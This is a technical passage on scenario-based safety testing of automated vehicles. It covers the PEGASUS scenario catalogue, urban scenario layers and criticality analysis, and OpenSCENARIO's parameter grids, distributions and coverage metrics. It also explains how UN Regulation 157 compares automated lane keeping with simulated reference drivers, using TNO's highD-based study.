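The ranges come from Steininger's traffic jam scenario, which leaves layers 3 and 6 empty, so the entries for those two are illustrative.

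The project's catalogue of motorway scenarios concentrates on layer 4. To derive these scenarios, engineers imagined the ego vehicle driving straight ahead at constant speed and asked what would hit it. They called this object the challenger. The challenger can hit the front, the rear or a side of the ego vehicle. If it hits the front, it must be a slower car ahead in the same lane, a car that cuts in from ahead in another lane, or a car that starts further back and cuts in after overtaking. The engineers worked through collisions at the rear and sides in the same way.

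Other vehicles appear in a scenario only if they make it harder or help to explain it. A lorry in the next lane can rule out swerving, a van can hide the challenger until the last moment, and a car braking further ahead can force the challenger to change lanes. These vehicles need fewer parameters than the challenger. For example, testers can describe a row of cars with a gap in it by the position and size of the gap instead of the movements of every car.

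The catalogue is finite because a vehicle can be hit on only a few sides, from a few starting positions. Within each entry, however, speeds, gaps and times vary continuously, so the parameter space is infinite. Even with coarse steps, nine scenarios produced about 10³¹ combinations. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* points out that dividing all possible scenarios into classes does not by itself reduce the testing effort. Testers save work only where they can justify leaving a class out.

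The catalogue excludes crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as a car that loses its grip and leaves the road. It also assumes that the ego vehicle is driving normally until the challenger arrives, so it misses crashes that begin with the ego vehicle's own error. In ISO's example, a car brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, although nothing ahead is on a collision course, and the vehicle behind may then run into it.

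### Frequencies from recorded traffic

Recordings can also show how often a situation occurs, which testers need if they want to turn test results into an estimate of risk. Hungar's presentation uses the standard formula, which adds up the risk R over all hazardous situations h:

R = Σ E_h × C_h × S_h

E is the exposure, or how often the situation occurs per unit of time. C is the probability that it ends in an accident, and S is the severity of that accident.

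Suppose that over some distance other cars cut in ten times with a gap of 5 m and a hundred times with a gap of 9 m. If the system crashes in 30% of the 5 m cases and 10% of the 9 m cases, there are three crashes at 5 m and ten at 9 m. The 5 m gap is more dangerous but contributes less to the risk because it is rarer. In Hungar's illustration of a cut-in, the risk is likewise highest at a gap of about 9 m, although narrower gaps are more dangerous. Each simulated run gives one value of C, and testers can run fewer simulations where a crash is unlikely. Weighting by exposure would give a measure of risk, which failures on hand-picked cases do not provide.

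According to the presentation, this approach would work given a reliable simulator, a complete test specification, and values for exposure (E), controllability (C) and severity (S). Tests can measure controllability, but in 2018 Hungar found few valid data on exposure and only rough models of severity.

More recording would fill only some of these gaps, partly because people were driving in most of the recordings. As Speh and colleagues observe, an ADS that keeps the legal distance leaves a larger gap in front of it than most drivers do, so other cars will probably cut in more often. The frequency of cut-ins therefore depends partly on the system under test. People also keep many situations from becoming dangerous by anticipating them, and nobody knows how many, because a recording shows only that nothing happened.

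A recording is also a limited sample. If a particular combination does not appear in a million recorded kilometres, the formula from the first section gives 95% confidence only that it occurs less than three times per million kilometres. A combination that causes one fatal crash in several hundred million kilometres will almost certainly be missing. Some methods choose parameter values according to their recorded frequency, and may therefore leave out unlikely combinations that are critical. *Fundamental Considerations* traces this risk to the assumption that more frequent scenarios matter more for the safety argument.

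For learned components, the most important point is that the PEGASUS database was built on lists of objects with their positions and movements. Such a list can record that a car was 25 m ahead and approaching the lane, but not how that car looked to a camera with the sun behind it. Speh and colleagues write that perception did not fit properly into a project that treated the driving function as a black box and concentrated on traffic situations.

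### Sensor models and other open problems

Bosch built models of a camera and a radar for the simulation. Its camera model takes the simulator's list of the objects actually present and changes it as a camera might. It removes objects that are too far away, outside the field of view or hidden behind another vehicle, adds noise and random faults, and lowers the probability of detection with distance, rain and fog. The model worked in two commercial simulators, which showed that a sensor model could be moved between them through a common interface. The model did not yet recognise traffic signs or traffic lights.

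Such a model contains only the weaknesses engineers have put into it. If low sun delays real detection but the model has no rule for low sun, every simulated cut-in will be as easy to detect at sunset as at noon. The engineers had planned a second camera model that would calculate realistic images, with glare, shadows, motion blur and dirt on the lens. They estimated that it would need at least 30 eight-megapixel images per second. They ran out of time, partly because the necessary interfaces arrived too late. Questions such as how to describe the surfaces of materials also remained open.

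The partners also agreed on a way to validate sensor models. Engineers would record a real situation, recreate it in the simulator, and compare the real sensor's output with the model's. Nobody did this during the project, because an exact recreation required the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings and the path of every moving object, which PEGASUS could not collect. A later section covers whether a simulation can be trusted without this check.

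The partners also looked for a single number that would express how safe a system is, and concluded that they would not find one. They could not guarantee that the catalogue was complete or determine the probability of a concrete scenario, so they could not calculate an accident rate to compare with that of human drivers. Bosch's engineers did not claim that their list of use cases for the motorway system was complete either, because nobody could work through all the variations in a reasonable time.

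Speh and colleagues also explain why a criticality metric cannot find automation risks, the project's term for dangers that arise because a machine is driving. The situations involved are harmless until the system makes a mistake, so a search of recorded human traffic misses them. The project proposed looking for automation risks separately, through systematic analysis, and turning each suspected risk into a test scenario. This works only if someone suspects the risk and the scenario provokes it. The method can reveal an unsuspected triggering condition only by chance, when a selected or varied scenario happens to include it.

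By June 2019 the project had produced a method and an example of the tools needed to apply it. Steininger concluded that valid statistical proof of safety was impossible before a system went on sale, and that manufacturers would have to keep monitoring and improving it afterwards. The test-distance calculations in the first section lead to the same conclusion.

### Into the city

Two successor projects addressed urban traffic. VVM developed verification and validation methods for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which do not depend on a person to take over, and SET Level worked on development and testing by simulation. The motorway catalogue was of limited use to them because it covers traffic moving in one direction along one road. At a junction, vehicles arrive from several directions, pedestrians cross, and buildings and hedges can hide both.

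*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the VVM project, extended the layer model and resolved contradictions in earlier versions. It moved traffic signs and traffic lights to layer 1, with the road. Layer 2 now holds roadside structures that motorways mostly lack, such as buildings, trees, street lamps and bus shelters. Layer 4 includes pedestrians, cyclists, trams, animals and objects such as a drink can that a child kicks into the street.

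The new rules sort objects by what happens to them during the scenario. A tree standing beside the road belongs to layer 2. It belongs to layer 4 while it is falling, and to layer 3 if it lies across the road for the whole scenario. A traffic light's post belongs to layer 1 and its current colour to layer 6. Layers 1 to 3 therefore stay constant while a scenario runs. Engineers can reuse layers 1 and 2 for every recording at the same junction and only have to update layer 3, for instance when roadworks begin.

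The layers also help testers decide what to leave out. A planner that already receives correct object positions can be tested with only the road and the moving objects, whereas testing a perception system also requires roadside structures and weather. The Darmstadt engineers hoped for the same saving when they tested the layers of the driving function separately.

Scholtes and colleagues kept the model independent of any particular vehicle, so it omits the friction coefficient, which depends on the tyre as well as the road, and occlusion, which depends on the observer's position. Engineers have to calculate both from other entries. Scholtes and colleagues also left machine perception to future work. To describe what a camera or radar receives, the model would have to include reflections, dirt and the materials of all surrounding surfaces, and it might no longer be independent of the observer.

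When Scholtes and colleagues tried the model on a drone recording of a real junction, they could easily fill in the first four layers. For layer 5, they could say that the road was dry and that objects cast shadows, but they would have needed more data for a complete description. Layer 6 was harder still, because a video does not show the strength of the mobile network. Moving to the city thus added many more objects to the description, but not the information about how sensors perceive them.

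### Looking for causes of danger

With so many objects, listing values for every parameter is even less practical than on a motorway. In VVM, Neurohr and colleagues developed a different approach, criticality analysis, to find out which factors make traffic dangerous and why. Experts first propose a factor, such as an obstructed view, then check in recordings, simulations or accident data whether situations with this factor are more critical. They then work out how the factor leads to danger and derive scenarios from this causal chain.

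Software can help with the search if it has a precise vocabulary. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds the six-layer model into an urban traffic ontology, which formally describes things, their properties and the relations between them. The layers organise the ontology at the top level, and the ontology adds the detail a program needs to recognise, for example, that a parked van stands between a car and a pedestrian.

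The argument for this approach is that there should be far fewer causes than combinations of parameter values. A pedestrian may step out from behind a van, a hedge, a bus shelter or an advertising pillar, each of which can have countless sizes and positions. All of these affect the car's braking through the distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible. If the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 19 m to stop from 50 km/h and 8.5 m from 30 km/h. A pedestrian who appears 15 m ahead is in danger at 50 km/h but not at 30 km/h, whatever the obstacle. Testers can therefore vary visible distance and speed instead of modelling every obstacle.

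This approach has several limits. Experts can overlook a cause, and *Fundamental Considerations* notes that even a systematic search cannot guarantee completeness. Data can reveal an overlooked cause only if its effects were recorded, and recordings of human drivers don't show automation risks. Testers who know that an obstructed view matters still have to choose which distances to try, and to vary the remaining parameters.

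Causes can also combine, as the low sun and the slippery road do in the cut-in example. A list of 100 causes contains 161,700 sets of three and about 1.2 billion sets of six. Combining causes therefore also produces a combinatorial explosion, although from a much lower starting point, and knowing how causes work may rule out many of the sets.

A learned detector also weakens the argument, because the van and the hedge are interchangeable only if the car recognises the pedestrian equally well beside both. A detector might immediately recognise a person in front of a white van but miss the same person against a hedge with the sun shining through it. Experts would then have to treat the background as a separate cause, and they may have no reason to suspect it before the detector fails.

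*Fundamental Considerations* describes the underlying problem as a lack of smoothness: a learned classifier can change its output after minor changes in the input, so testers cannot easily infer from one result how it will handle similar cases. Even when experts understand a cause in terms of vehicles and roads, they may therefore be unable to predict which instances of it a detector will get wrong.

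Researchers continue to use and revise these ideas. According to Speh and colleagues, the SOTIF standard adopted PEGASUS's way of specifying scenarios. In their 2025 work on scenario formalisms, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues were still working out what engineers mean by a concrete scenario. The 2026 paper on vulnerable road users cited in the first section explores ways to assess criticality independently of the scenario, so that danger to a pedestrian can be recognized without first matching the situation to a catalogue entry.

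## What OpenSCENARIO can and cannot express

The PEGASUS partners used more than one simulator, so they needed a common way to describe scenarios. During the project, the simulation company VIRES promoted a file format called OpenSCENARIO. Neurohr and colleagues report that the format later moved to ASAM, a standards association for automation and measuring systems. ASAM released its first version of the format in March 2020.

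Two standards now share the name OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO XML is a file format, and its current version, 1.4.0, appeared in May 2026. OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is a programming language for scenarios, and its version 2.2.0 appeared on 19 March 2026. The two are incompatible, but ASAM first numbered them 1.x and 2.x, which made the language look like a newer edition of the file format. ASAM gave them separate names to prevent confusion, according to its *5 Backward compatibility*.

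An engineer uses an XML file to set out what each road user does and when. A DSL program contains conditions that a scenario must meet, and a tool looks for scenarios that meet them. ASAM (2026) intends XML mainly for precise, predictable scenarios and DSL for testing on a large scale. A tool can also read a general description in DSL and write out individual scenarios in XML.

### What the simulator has to supply

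A scenario file is only one part of a simulation. The road network comes from a separate file, for example in ASAM's OpenDRIVE format. ASAM's *Introduction* to the XML standard also excludes models of driver behaviour, the detailed physics of vehicle motion, the set-up of the test and the verdict on whether the system passed. The file can describe the ego vehicle, but the ADS that drives it comes from outside the file. This separation lets engineers run the same scenario with different systems and with each new version of a system.

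For learned components, the treatment of weather matters most. An engineer can set the time of day and the weather in the file, but the standard doesn't define how a simulator should interpret them. One simulator may produce glare on the camera lens when the sun is low, while another only changes the colour of the sky. ASAM (2026) accepts that the same file may not give the same results on different simulators.

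OpenSCENARIO DSL also includes abstract road descriptions, test coverage goals and checks on the system's behaviour. It still needs a simulator and a system to test.

### A cut-in as a grid of values

An engineer writes the cut-in scenario in XML by combining triggers and actions. The other car drives in the right lane at a constant speed and starts to move left when the gap between the two cars reaches a chosen value. The engineer can write parameter names instead of numbers, and the simulator replaces each name with a value when it loads the file.

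A second file, the parameter value distribution file, contains the instructions for varying these values. As ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* explains, the engineer can give each parameter a list of values, or a lower limit, an upper limit and a step width. For the cut-in, the file could contain these (invented) entries:

| Parameter | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 60–130 km/h in steps of 10 | 8 |
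| Speed of the other car | 50–120 km/h in steps of 10 | 8 |
| Gap when the lane change starts | 5–50 m in steps of 5 | 10 |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–2.5 m/s in steps of 0.5 | 5 |
| Friction between tyre and road | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 3 |

The tool runs every combination of parameter values (their Cartesian product), so two short files produce 8 × 8 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 9,600 runs. With 1,000 computers and ten seconds per run, they take about a minute and a half. If the engineer adds the direction of the sun in steps of 1°, the file grows by one entry, but the number of runs rises to 3,456,000, which take nearly ten hours. If the camera model ignores glare, only 9,600 of those runs test anything different.

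The grid also contains situations that the engineer didn't want. The car cutting in should be slower than the ego vehicle, but the XML standard offers no way to require that one parameter be smaller than another. As a result, the other car is at least as fast as the ego vehicle in 28 of the 64 pairs of speeds, which account for 4,200 of the 9,600 runs. The original definition of a logical scenario by Menzel and colleagues allowed such conditions between parameters. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners did not adopt them, so they never became part of the standard.

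An engineer can avoid invalid combinations by listing complete sets of values. The 36 valid pairs of speeds would go into the file as a list, and the remaining parameters would stay as ranges, which leaves 5,400 runs. Such a list can also hold a t-wise test set if another program has calculated it. But someone has to produce a new list whenever the steps change. With speeds in steps of 5 km/h instead of 10, the 36 valid pairs become 134.

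### Random values and lost correlations

Instead of running the whole grid, engineers can have the tool draw values at random. They choose the number of runs, a seed for the random numbers and a distribution for each parameter. The standard offers normal, log-normal, uniform and Poisson distributions, histograms, and lists of values with probabilities. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it can stay at 9,600 when the sun is added to the scenario. However, 9,600 runs can cover at most 0.3% of the 3,456,000 combinations in the grid.

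A more serious limitation is that each of these distributions applies to a single parameter. The tool draws every value independently of the others, whereas in real traffic many of them are related. For example, drivers tend to accept short gaps in slow, dense traffic and leave longer ones at high speed. Suppose that recordings contain cut-ins at only two speeds and two gaps:

| Ego vehicle's speed | Gap | Share of recorded cut-ins | Share of independent draws |
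|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 8 m | 45% | 25% |
| 40 km/h | 50 m | 5% | 25% |
| 120 km/h | 8 m | 5% | 25% |
| 120 km/h | 50 m | 45% | 25% |

Half of the cut-ins happen at each speed and half at each gap, so each parameter has the right distribution on its own. But drawing them independently produces short gaps at high speed five times too often. If the system crashes in 2% of those cases and in no others, its true crash rate is 0.1% of cut-ins, but the simulation gives 0.5%.

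Independent sampling can also make a dangerous combination too rare. Low sun and slippery roads both occur on winter mornings. Suppose each is present in 10% of driving and they occur together in 6%. Independent draws combine them in only 1% of runs, so a programme of 10,000 runs contains about 100 such cases instead of 600. In the cut-in example, these are the cases that end in a crash. When the aim is to find rare failures, this error matters more than making such combinations too common, which mostly wastes computing time and makes the system look worse than it is.

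Engineers can sample correlated parameter values in a separate program and write them into the distribution file as complete sets. The file then contains the values but not the statistical model that produced them. The standard also permits custom distributions, but these work only in applications that implement them.

### A cut-in as a set of conditions

In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the engineer can state the missing condition directly. The part of the cut-in that concerns speeds and distances could look like this:

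```
scenario cut_in:
    ego_speed: speed
    other_speed: speed
    gap: length
    keep(ego_speed in [60kph..130kph])
    keep(other_speed in [50kph..120kph])
    keep(other_speed < ego_speed)
    keep(gap in [5m..50m])
```

Each line that begins with "keep" is a constraint that every test the tool generates must satisfy. The third constraint excludes all cases in which the other car isn't slower, whatever the step width, so nobody has to list those cases.

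Constraints can also prevent physically impossible tests. ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction* includes a logical scenario in which a car has 24 seconds to accelerate from an initial speed of 0–20 km/h to a final speed of 40–80 km/h. Its start and end positions can be 90 to 325 m apart. But a car that accelerates steadily from a standstill to 40 km/h in that time covers about 133 m, so it can't reach a point 325 m away. If the engineer has specified how speed, time and distance are related, a tool can reject this combination before simulating it.

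Engineers can also use constraints to write an abstract scenario, which is a formal description, readable by people and software, of what a situation is about. It is more general than a logical scenario but, unlike a functional scenario, does not need a person to interpret it. In one of ASAM's examples, an emergency vehicle cuts in from the right on any road with at least two lanes. The description contains no map or speeds. A tool can choose a police car, an ambulance or a fire engine, find a suitable stretch of road and work out the timing. ASAM notes that nobody could convert an abstract scenario into a finite set of logical ones, because even a single map offers endless locations and speeds.

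Engineers can also build larger scenarios out of smaller ones. In another of ASAM's examples, the emergency vehicle cuts in while a person crosses the road and either a snowstorm or a mechanical failure occurs. Such mixtures may well produce combinations that no engineer would have written individually. However, the tool can only combine things that someone has defined. The language comes with a library of road users, roads and actions, but in ASAM's example an engineer has to add the emergency vehicle to the library.

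### Where the combinations go

Neurohr and colleagues at DLR compared logical and abstract scenarios in 2025. In theory, abstract scenarios can describe more, because something that can switch on or off at every instant of continuous time has more possible histories than any finite number of numerical parameters can label. This argument fails if time advances in discrete steps, as it does in a simulator. Neurohr and colleagues think the two kinds of scenario are probably equally expressive in practice.

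In practice, they differ in how much effort they take to write. In the DLR example, a tractor drives along a country road at no more than 40 km/h, with n cars behind it and m cars approaching from the other direction. The abstract scenario has three phases. In the first, the n cars are behind the tractor. In the third, they are ahead of it and the oncoming cars have passed. The second phase is empty, so the scenario allows any way of getting from the first to the third.

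The n cars can overtake in n! different orders (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), and they can end up in n! different orders afterwards. Each car can also let some of the oncoming cars pass before it pulls out. The number of possibilities is therefore at least

(n!)² × (n + m)! / (n! × m!)

Three cars behind the tractor and two approaching it give 36 × 10 = 360 possibilities. Five cars behind and four approaching give more than 1.8 million, although the description is hardly any longer. These numbers don't include differences in speed or distance. To express the same situation as a logical scenario, an engineer would need parameters for every order of overtaking and models of drivers who can carry each one out. Neurohr and colleagues consider this practically impossible even with three cars behind and two approaching.

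The combinatorial problem returns when a tool has to choose which combinations to simulate. Software can usually draw thousands of concrete scenarios from a logical scenario in seconds, because it only has to pick values from ranges. To draw them from an abstract scenario, it has to solve a system of constraints that extends over time. Some tools use solvers that search for values satisfying all the conditions. Scenic, a non-ASAM language, draws values at random and discards those that violate a condition, but it may never find a valid scenario. For some very expressive languages, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a valid scenario exists.

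Abstract scenarios are clearly better for finding a situation in recorded traffic, because software can check directly whether a recording meets the conditions. With a logical scenario, the software would have to work out which starting values and driver models could have produced the recording. The DLR comparison is theoretical and gives proof sketches rather than full proofs. Neurohr and colleagues left a practical comparison to future work.

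### How often a permitted case occurs

Constraints determine which combinations a tool may draw, but not how often it draws each one. ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) to version 2.2.0 confirms that the language has no built-in distribution function for parameter values, so two tools can follow the standard and still test different combinations.

With speeds in steps of 10 km/h, the cut-in has 36 permitted speed pairs. One tool might draw evenly from these pairs, so that the pair of 60 km/h for the ego vehicle and 50 km/h for the other car comes up in 2.8% of runs. Another might first draw the ego vehicle's speed evenly from its eight values and then choose a slower speed for the other car. Since 50 km/h is the only permitted value below 60, the same pair would then come up in 12.5% of runs, and neither frequency is based on real traffic.

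Engineers can fill this gap with a function written in another programming language. ASAM's *Annex C*, from version 2.1.0, shows how to use one to draw the ego vehicle's speed from a normal distribution. Such a function could also draw correlated values, which the random distributions in XML cannot do. But anyone who receives the scenario also needs the function, and an auditor who wants to know how often low sun and a slippery road occurred together has to read its code. According to the annex, built-in distributions are planned. Both standards are currently in maintenance mode, in which ASAM collects change requests.

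### Buckets, targets and cross coverage

Engineers want to know which values their tests reached. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the "cover" directive lets them choose a quantity, when to measure it, and the intervals, or buckets, into which the results fall. ASAM's *7.5 Coverage* (version 2.1.0) gives the example of the ego vehicle's speed at the start of a lane change, with a range of 10 to 130 km/h divided into 12 buckets of 10 km/h each. Engineers can also set a target, the number of measurements a bucket needs to count as complete.

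Suppose that they measure the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's relative speed and the gap, each with 12 buckets. Taken separately, the three quantities have 36 buckets, and 12 well-chosen runs can put one measurement in each. Many combinations of speed and gap would then remain untested. To see them, engineers can use cross coverage, which creates a cell for every combination of buckets:

12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 cells

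ASAM's introduction to coverage gives the example of trying every combination at least 50 times. With one lane change per run, the 1,728 combinations require at least 86,400 runs, which would take ten days on a single computer at ten seconds per run. This minimum assumes that no run repeats a combination already tried 50 times. If a tool chose combinations at random with equal probability, it would need roughly 135,000 runs on average to try each one at least 50 times. Adding a fourth quantity with 12 buckets raises the minimum to more than a million runs. Engineers can also cross the quantities two at a time, which amounts to pairwise coverage.

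Some cells may stay empty because of the system under test. A cautious ADS that slows down whenever a car drifts towards its lane may never be driving at 130 km/h when the gap is short. Engineers have to find out whether the combination is impossible with this system or their tests merely failed to produce it. They can set the tool to ignore certain values, but they have to work out themselves which ones are safe to ignore.

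A bucket can also be full when failures within its range haven't been tested. In the cut-in from the first section, late detection on the slippery road leads to a crash unless the gap is at least about 27 m, so a bucket from 20 to 30 m contains both crashes and safe stops. One run at 28 m fills the bucket without a crash, and so do fifty runs at 28 m, because the target is only a number of measurements, which can all be taken at the same gap.

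By default, a tool records coverage at the end of a scenario. Foretellix, which makes test software and helped write the standard, warns in *Behavior monitoring* that its tool doesn't reach this point if the scenario fails. The measurements from that run are then missing unless the engineer has chosen another moment to record them. Measuring the gap at the start of the lane change avoids this problem.

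Version 2.1.0 is ambiguous about how to calculate the coverage percentages often used in test reports. Its coverage chapter describes a grade, the number of buckets reached divided by the total, so three out of five gives 60%. However, the calculation of the grade is not part of the specification. If an engineer specifies no buckets for a large numerical type, ASAM describes five (the minimum, the maximum and three in between), while Foretellix uses one for the entire range. A single measured speed would therefore count as 20% coverage under ASAM's description and 100% in Foretellix's tool.

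The contents list for version 2.2.0 still includes a coverage chapter (ASAM, 2026). ASAM's *Versioning of standards* allows a minor release like this one to add functions but requires it to remain compatible with earlier releases, so existing coverage goals should carry over from 2.1.0. A coverage percentage means little unless the test report also names the buckets, the targets, the version of the standard and the tool that calculated it.

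### Choices that remain with the user

A common format makes tests easier to exchange and repeat. A supplier can send a carmaker the same cut-in scenario it simulated, so both can discuss the result without first having to agree on what the other car did. After fixing a fault, developers can rerun the same 9,600 cases on the new software and see which results changed.

Engineers can also write down their coverage goals before testing starts, so that an auditor can compare the plan with the results. The auditor has to check the goals themselves, because a project may change goals that came with a scenario library without editing the library. Some changes are sensible, such as removing buckets above 60 km/h for a system limited to that speed. But a project can also raise its reported coverage by making the buckets wider. If each of the three quantities has three buckets instead of 12, there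 are only 27 cells, and a target of 50 per cell takes at least 1,350 runs instead of 86,400.

Neither standard contains a rule for choosing the buckets, steps or ranges. ASAM's *9.1 Writing reusable scenarios* recommends wide ranges so that tests can include unusual cases, and warns against fixing details too early. Wider ranges need more runs. If an engineer extends the gap in the XML example from 50 to 80 m at the same step width, the grid grows from 9,600 runs to 15,360. Coarser steps would reduce the number but could skip a narrow region where the system fails.

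The engineer also chooses which parameters to vary. Both standards can describe the direction of the sun, but neither requires the engineer to vary it. If nobody does, the sun's direction is the same in all 9,600 cut-ins.

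## How a UN regulation reduced motorway traffic to three scenarios

OpenSCENARIO leaves the choice of scenarios and parameters to its users. Regulators made part of that choice themselves in *UN Regulation No. 157*, under which countries approve automated lane keeping systems (ALKS). An ALKS keeps a car in its lane on a motorway and controls its speed, while the driver stays ready to take over. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. The original text covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, a version history on the website GlobalAutoRegs. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023 and permitted lane changes.

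The central rule is that the activated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The two adjectives shrink the parameter space by excluding situations too unusual to expect and crashes that even a good driver could not have avoided. To apply the rule, however, somebody has to define both limits numerically.

### A simulated driver as the benchmark

To decide what is preventable, the regulation proposes a comparison with a computer model of a skilled and attentive human driver. The comparison uses three scenarios, whose main parameters de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, set out roughly as follows:

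| Scenario | What happens | Parameters besides the initial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | A car moves into the lane ahead of the ego vehicle | Speeds of both cars, sideways speed of the other car |
| Cut-out | The car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle | Speeds of both cars, sideways speed of the car leaving, its distance from the stationary vehicle |
| Braking lead vehicle | The car ahead slows down | Its initial speed, final speed and average deceleration |

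Testers choose a value for each parameter and simulate the model driver in the resulting concrete scenario. If the model driver avoids a collision, the collision counts as preventable and the ALKS has to avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, a crash by the ALKS with the same values doesn't break the rule.

The model driver reacts when the time to collision (TTC) falls below two seconds. It starts to brake 0.6 seconds later and needs another 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.59 m/s². In the cut-in from the first section, the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster than the other car, and the model driver needs a gap of about 15 m to avoid a crash. A separate paragraph of the regulation sets a TTC above which the system must avoid a collision. A second driver model, one of four that de Gelder and Op den Camp compared, follows this paragraph. It reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6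 m/s². It needs a gap of only

0.35 s × 10 m/s + (10 m/s)² / (2 × 6 m/s²) ≈ 12 m

At a gap of 13 m, the collision is therefore preventable for the second model and unpreventable for the first.

At the original 25 m, both models stop in time on a dry road. On the slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the first model crashes. It waits until the gap has shrunk to 20 m, loses another 6 m before it brakes, and then needs 17 m when only 14 m remain. As calculated earlier, an ADS that brakes at once avoids this crash, but one whose detector is delayed a second by the low sun does not. By the model driver's standard, the ADS's crash would be unpreventable. But this comparison is never made, because neither friction nor sunlight is a parameter in the three scenarios.

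The model driver is only one part of the approval. The regulation, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. Manufacturers must demonstrate this in tests and during an inspection of their safety approach. If someone had found the crash on the slippery road, an inspector could therefore object to it.

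### Recorded traffic and its simplified copies

In the regulation's cut-in, the other car keeps a constant speed and moves sideways at a constant rate. Real drivers brake a little, hesitate or speed up. As part of the European project SUNRISE, De Gelder and Op den Camp of the Dutch research organisation TNO studied whether leaving out such details changes the outcome of a test.

They used highD, a dataset of drone videos from six places on German motorways, and treated each of its vehicles once as the ego vehicle. This gave them 109,986 recordings, which contained 2,992 cut-ins, 3,069 cut-outs and 20,351 cases of a braking lead vehicle. They kept the more demanding ones:

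- 362 cut-ins in which the other car was more than 5% slower than the ego vehicle and less than two seconds ahead of it
- 819 cut-outs with another vehicle further ahead that was slower than the ego vehicle
- 482 braking cases with a deceleration of more than 2 m/s²

None of the recordings contained a crash or near-crash. To produce failures, the researchers simulated every case at ten initial headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. Headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead. At 108 km/h, the gaps ranged from 60 m down to 6 m. Each driver model went through 16,630 simulations. Drivers on German motorways rarely follow each other at 0.2 seconds, so the failure counts are not crash rates for those roads.

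Besides the two models based on the regulation, the study included two from other research. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) brakes as soon as the ego vehicle is too close to the other car both lengthways and sideways. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes gently as soon as either of its two risk measures rises above zero. A run failed if it had a collision, a TTC of one second or less, or a brake threat number of 0.8 or more. The brake threat number measures how hard it is to avoid a collision by braking. It is 0 when there is no threat and above 1 when braking can no longer prevent the collision.

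With the other vehicles moving as recorded, the four models had these numbers of collisions:

| Driver model | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Braking lead vehicle (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's TTC paragraph | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Regulation's model driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

All four models are supposed to represent a skilled and attentive driver, yet in the braking scenario one crashed 2,202 times and another six times. Both models based on the regulation brake too late because they brake only once the TTC is low, and TTC doesn't account for the car ahead slowing down. If regulators judged these 4,820 cases by the regulation's model driver, they would excuse an ALKS for crashing in 27% of them, compared with about 0.1% if they used RSS. De Gelder and Op den Camp did not try to determine which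 model comes closest to a good human driver.

The cut-in results also show that TTC can miss collisions. RSS had 266 collisions but only 157 runs that failed on TTC. In some of the collisions, the other car hit the ego vehicle from the side without ever being in front of it, so the simulation had no TTC to calculate.

### Failures that simplification hid or invented

The researchers then replaced the recorded movements with simplified ones and ran the simulations again. If both versions of a scenario fail, the result is a true positive. If only the recorded version fails, the simplification has hidden a failure (a false negative). If only the simplified version fails, it has invented one (a false positive). Recall is the share of real failures that the simplified scenarios reproduce, and precision is the share of their failures that are real:

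Recall = TP / (TP + FN), Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × Recall × Precision / (Recall + Precision)

If 100 scenarios fail as recorded, 120 fail when simplified, and 80 fail in both forms, recall is 80%, precision is 67% and the F1 score is 0.73. A "real" failure here is only a failure in the simulation with the recorded movements, which is itself a model.

For the cut-in, the regulation's simplification gave better results once the researchers added the other car's average acceleration as a parameter. Removing a parameter usually made the results much worse. In one version, they dropped the sideways speed and had the other car move into the lane instantly. The ego vehicle then had less time to react, and it failed many runs that it had passed with the recorded movement.

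In the braking scenario, the error mostly went the other way. The regulation's description of the braking, by initial speed, final speed and average deceleration, hid many failures. A smoother, wave-shaped curve did no better. An invented example shows how an average can hide a failure. A car slows from 30 to 18 m/s in four seconds, first at 5 m/s² for two seconds and then at 1 m/s², and covers 88 m. At a steady 3 m/s², it reaches the same speed in the same time but covers 96 m, which gives the driver behind 8 m more room.

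The cut-out results depended heavily on the driver model. With constant speeds and an instant lane change, the F1 scores for RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model fell almost to zero, because the simplified scenarios missed nearly all the failures. With average accelerations included, an instant lane change gave almost the same results as a gradual one, so the instant lane change alone did not cause the drop. The scores are also unstable because there were few failures. RSS had only 21 collisions in the recorded cut-outs, so each one that a simplification misses lowers recall by almost five percentage points.

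De Gelder and Op den Camp also tried a statistical method, singular value decomposition. It describes each recorded curve of speed or position as a weighted sum of a few typical shapes and uses the weights as parameters. Four or five parameters generally gave the best results for cut-ins, and five were best in every braking case. In the cut-outs, even five were too few for RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model. These parameters are also harder to discuss with an inspector than a gap in metres.

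Testers who care only about safety might accept invented failures and concentrate on recall, though De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that a safe system could then fail its tests. An invented failure by the reference driver, however, makes the test more lenient. When the reference driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, and the ALKS no longer has to avoid it. If the lane change were instant, the ALKS would be excused from crashes that a careful driver could have prevented. The regulation avoids this particular error because it keeps the sideways speed.

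### Fewer parameters or truer verdicts

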